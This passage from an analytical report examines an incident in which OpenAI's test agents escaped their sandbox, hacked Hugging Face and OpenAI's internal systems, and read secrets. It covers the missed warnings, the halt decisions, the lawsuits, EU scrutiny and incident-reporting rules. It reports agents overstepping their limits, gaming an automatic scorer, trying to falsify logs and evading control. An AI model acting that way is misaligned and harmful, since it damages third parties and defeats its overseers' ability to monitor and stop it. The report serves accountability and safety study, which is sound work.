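| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests that afternoon |

OpenAI cautiously concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". PocketOS had nine seconds to save its database, whereas OpenAI had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the first theft of Hugging Face's credentials on 11 July.

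The warnings failed in different ways. On 27 June the tool worked, but the people who received the alert misjudged the danger, even though they traced it to the right test. The observation in May seems not to have reached the people responsible for responding to incidents. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond when a model misbehaves and who may pause its work, which suggests that neither was clear enough before.

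The on-call staff could easily become a moral crumple zone. They gave the advice that now looks worst, but it is not public whether they knew what the other team had seen in May, or whether someone more senior accepted their advice. Others had a better opportunity to intervene on 5 July, when they let the tests resume despite having proof that agents had seized control of an internal service.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this attack and adjusting its monitoring to recognise such behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would catch a different attack.

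### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face was the first to stop any of the agents' activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese model whose weights are public. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own servers but had no authority over them. They kept running at OpenAI and attacked its internal network for the next six days.

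OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time. Its alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by the following day. It reported shutting down the prototype's family of models by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the prototype itself on 25 July.

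The company as a whole clearly had authority and time, two of the four things that Jarmak thinks a person needs to stop a system. Its tools were weaker, and in late August it was still building a way to find and halt every test of a given type at once.

OpenAI has also introduced a stricter rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from its new monitors is false. Under such a rule, staff would have had to pause the test on 27 June, because they had traced that alert to something the agents were really doing. On 19 July, even allowing another half hour for the alert to reach someone, they would have had to act by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

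### How OpenAI found out

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company "only became aware of its loss of control after it was informed" by Hugging Face of the attack.

The technical report lets us reconcile most of this. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its own network, and nothing yet linked the alert to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI realised the incidents were the same when Hugging Face replied that the credentials were already cancelled. OpenAI therefore seems to have discovered on its own that its agents were out of control, but to have needed Hugging Face's help to learn whom they had attacked.

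If that is right, the state's wording goes too far. OpenAI's July wording was also misleading, because a reader could easily conclude that its security team had detected the attack on Hugging Face. Both accounts also omit the staff who had seen agents on the internet in May. The evidence for the 19 July alert comes from OpenAI, so a court would need the original alert and the messages the companies exchanged on 20 July to settle the matter.

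### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Its case rests on California's anti-hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant". LASST cites section 1714.46, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

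That section does not remove the word "knowingly" from the anti-hacking law. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth about something one strongly suspects. The warnings in May and June show that some staff knew the agents were escaping their limits, but not that anyone knew the agents would break into another company. The advice of 27 June looks more like a misjudgement than a decision not to find out. LASST would probably need internal messages to prove more.

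LASST was not the victim, so it also has to show that it has the right to sue. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) explains that LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and claims it lost money by diverting staff and funds to respond to the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

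LASST seeks a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents, and from using unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes it would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. The ban on unauthorised access mostly repeats what the law already requires, though violating a court order carries additional penalties. After another escape, the parties would again have to argue about what OpenAI knew, which is the central difficulty.

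OpenAI called the break-in "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November in the same court. Like LASST, the state named OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants and accused no individual employees, whereas in the Tempe case only the operator faced charges.

The state makes two main claims. The first is public nuisance, which generally covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. The second claim is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by assuring the public that it tested its models securely and monitored them well. In a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny's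 *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), Bonta said the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures".

These claims look easier to prove than LASST's. To show that OpenAI misled people, the state can compare the company's public assurances with its internal records, without proving that anyone knew about a particular break-in. Foreseeability is more open to dispute, because OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and the agents used previously unknown weaknesses. But once staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, an attack on an outside system was a foreseeable kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted the target.

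The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, and it might include brief escapes that harmed nobody. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but some of the other cases were still serious. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists incidents at the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. According to the state, some agents reached employee records that contained names, birth dates and addresses.

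California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance and change its practices. It also wants OpenAI to give up money it gained unlawfully and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts once, the total is

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted every person OpenAI had misled, a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

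OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The claim about misleading statements concerns what OpenAI itself told the public, so this reply does not answer it. The reply is stronger against the nuisance claim, because a court may consider what other developers do. But a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge whose test for negligence Herbosch uses, held a tugboat company liable for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them.

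Neither lawsuit would compensate Hugging Face. The company is not a party to LASST's case, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used the July announcement to thank OpenAI for its collaboration.

### Anthropic and the European Commission

OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta's models had also hacked real systems before release.

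The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

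Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October that it is uncertain whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that led the attack, so the exemption fits that model well. But if the exemption covers everything that happens in a test, a company's most dangerous accidents could involve models that the Act does not cover.

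There are at least three replies. First, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Second, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI could answer that it never meant the test to leave the laboratory. Third, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, is a commercial product whose developer has continuing duties under the Act. The third seems the strongest, but it covers only the smaller part of what happened. Both companies may have a further argument because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

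### Who can investigate?

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account so far. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to do the review, and the three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their written reasoning.

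The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce those answers within hours of finding one another. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that they had broken in to get the answers to the test. In August OpenAI added that its scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to defeat. The correction matters to a company trying to prevent another attack, because hiding the answers better would not have been enough.

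Forlini reports that OpenAI limited the review to the events of 7 to 13 July. On Redwood's website, Wijk and colleagues say the period began on 26 June, though METR describes the transcripts as focusing on the shorter period. Either way, the review left out the May warning and the 19 July alert. It also covered the agents' behaviour rather than the staff's decisions. OpenAI could redact the report, although the investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

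California can demand evidence that OpenAI would prefer not to share. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI sent back public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents. This is one side's account, but it shows that a subpoena does not guarantee getting documents quickly. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get them, because the court can order OpenAI to disclose evidence.

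No investigator of the Hugging Face attack is in the position that the NTSB had after the Tempe crash:

| Investigator | Access to evidence | What it examines | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | What OpenAI agreed to share | The agents' behaviour, mostly over one week | A public report |
| California | Subpoenas and court orders | Possible violations of state law | Court orders and penalties |
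| European Commission | Requests for information and its powers under the AI Act | Possible violations of the Act, if it applies | Fines and restrictions on models |
| NTSB, after the Tempe crash | Legal powers to investigate accidents | The whole accident, including the company and the regulators | Public findings and recommendations, with no ruling on liability |

METR and Redwood could not examine OpenAI's managers as the NTSB examined Uber's. California can, but only as OpenAI's opponent in court.

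That role makes it harder to get candid answers. OpenAI published a detailed technical report in August, and LASST quoted the company's own account against it the next month. Another company might publish less. The bar on using NTSB reports in civil claims avoids this problem, but claimants then have to prove the same facts again from other evidence.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents like this systematically and have the root causes of the most serious ones investigated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would like independent researchers to conduct these investigations, or at least review them. But if companies arranged these investigations voluntarily, each could still choose its investigators and the dates they examined, as OpenAI did.

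### What companies must report

An investigator cannot examine an incident that nobody has reported. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of event that count:

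- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

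The Hugging Face attack does not clearly fit any of them. Nobody has reported a death or injury, and under the law, "catastrophic" means on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth comes closest, because the agents tried to falsify their logs and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. But the state would still have to show that their deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A company could therefore lose control of its agents repeatedly without having to report it under this law.

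The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of high-risk systems have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest. These deadlines have little effect yet because the EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The theft of private data and code from Hugging Face might count as serious harm to property, but the research exemption could affect this duty as well.

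Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European definition leaves out near misses, and California's includes events that caused no harm only if they involve deception. In this case, near misses were the most useful warnings. If OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June within 15 days, its deadline would have been 12 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began. A report within 24 hours would have reached a regulator almost two weeks before the attack, but someone there would still have had to recognise the danger that OpenAI's staff had missed.

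### The five links in December 2026

| Link | Answered | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting system | OpenAI's research prototype led the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part | No significant dispute | Which models were involved in most of the 80 or more losses of control |
| Constraints | OpenAI reduced the safeguards and relied on isolation | Whether the isolation was adequate after the escapes in May and June | What the prompt prohibited, and who approved the restart on 7 July |
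| Monitor | OpenAI's staff had warnings in May, June and early July | Whether OpenAI first learned of its loss of control from its own alert or from Hugging Face | What the on-call staff knew on 27 June |
| Halt authority | Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | Whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner | Who could have overruled the advice of 27 June |
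| Liable party | No court has held anyone liable | Whether OpenAI broke California law, and whether the AI Act covers the tests | Whether Hugging Face will seek compensation |
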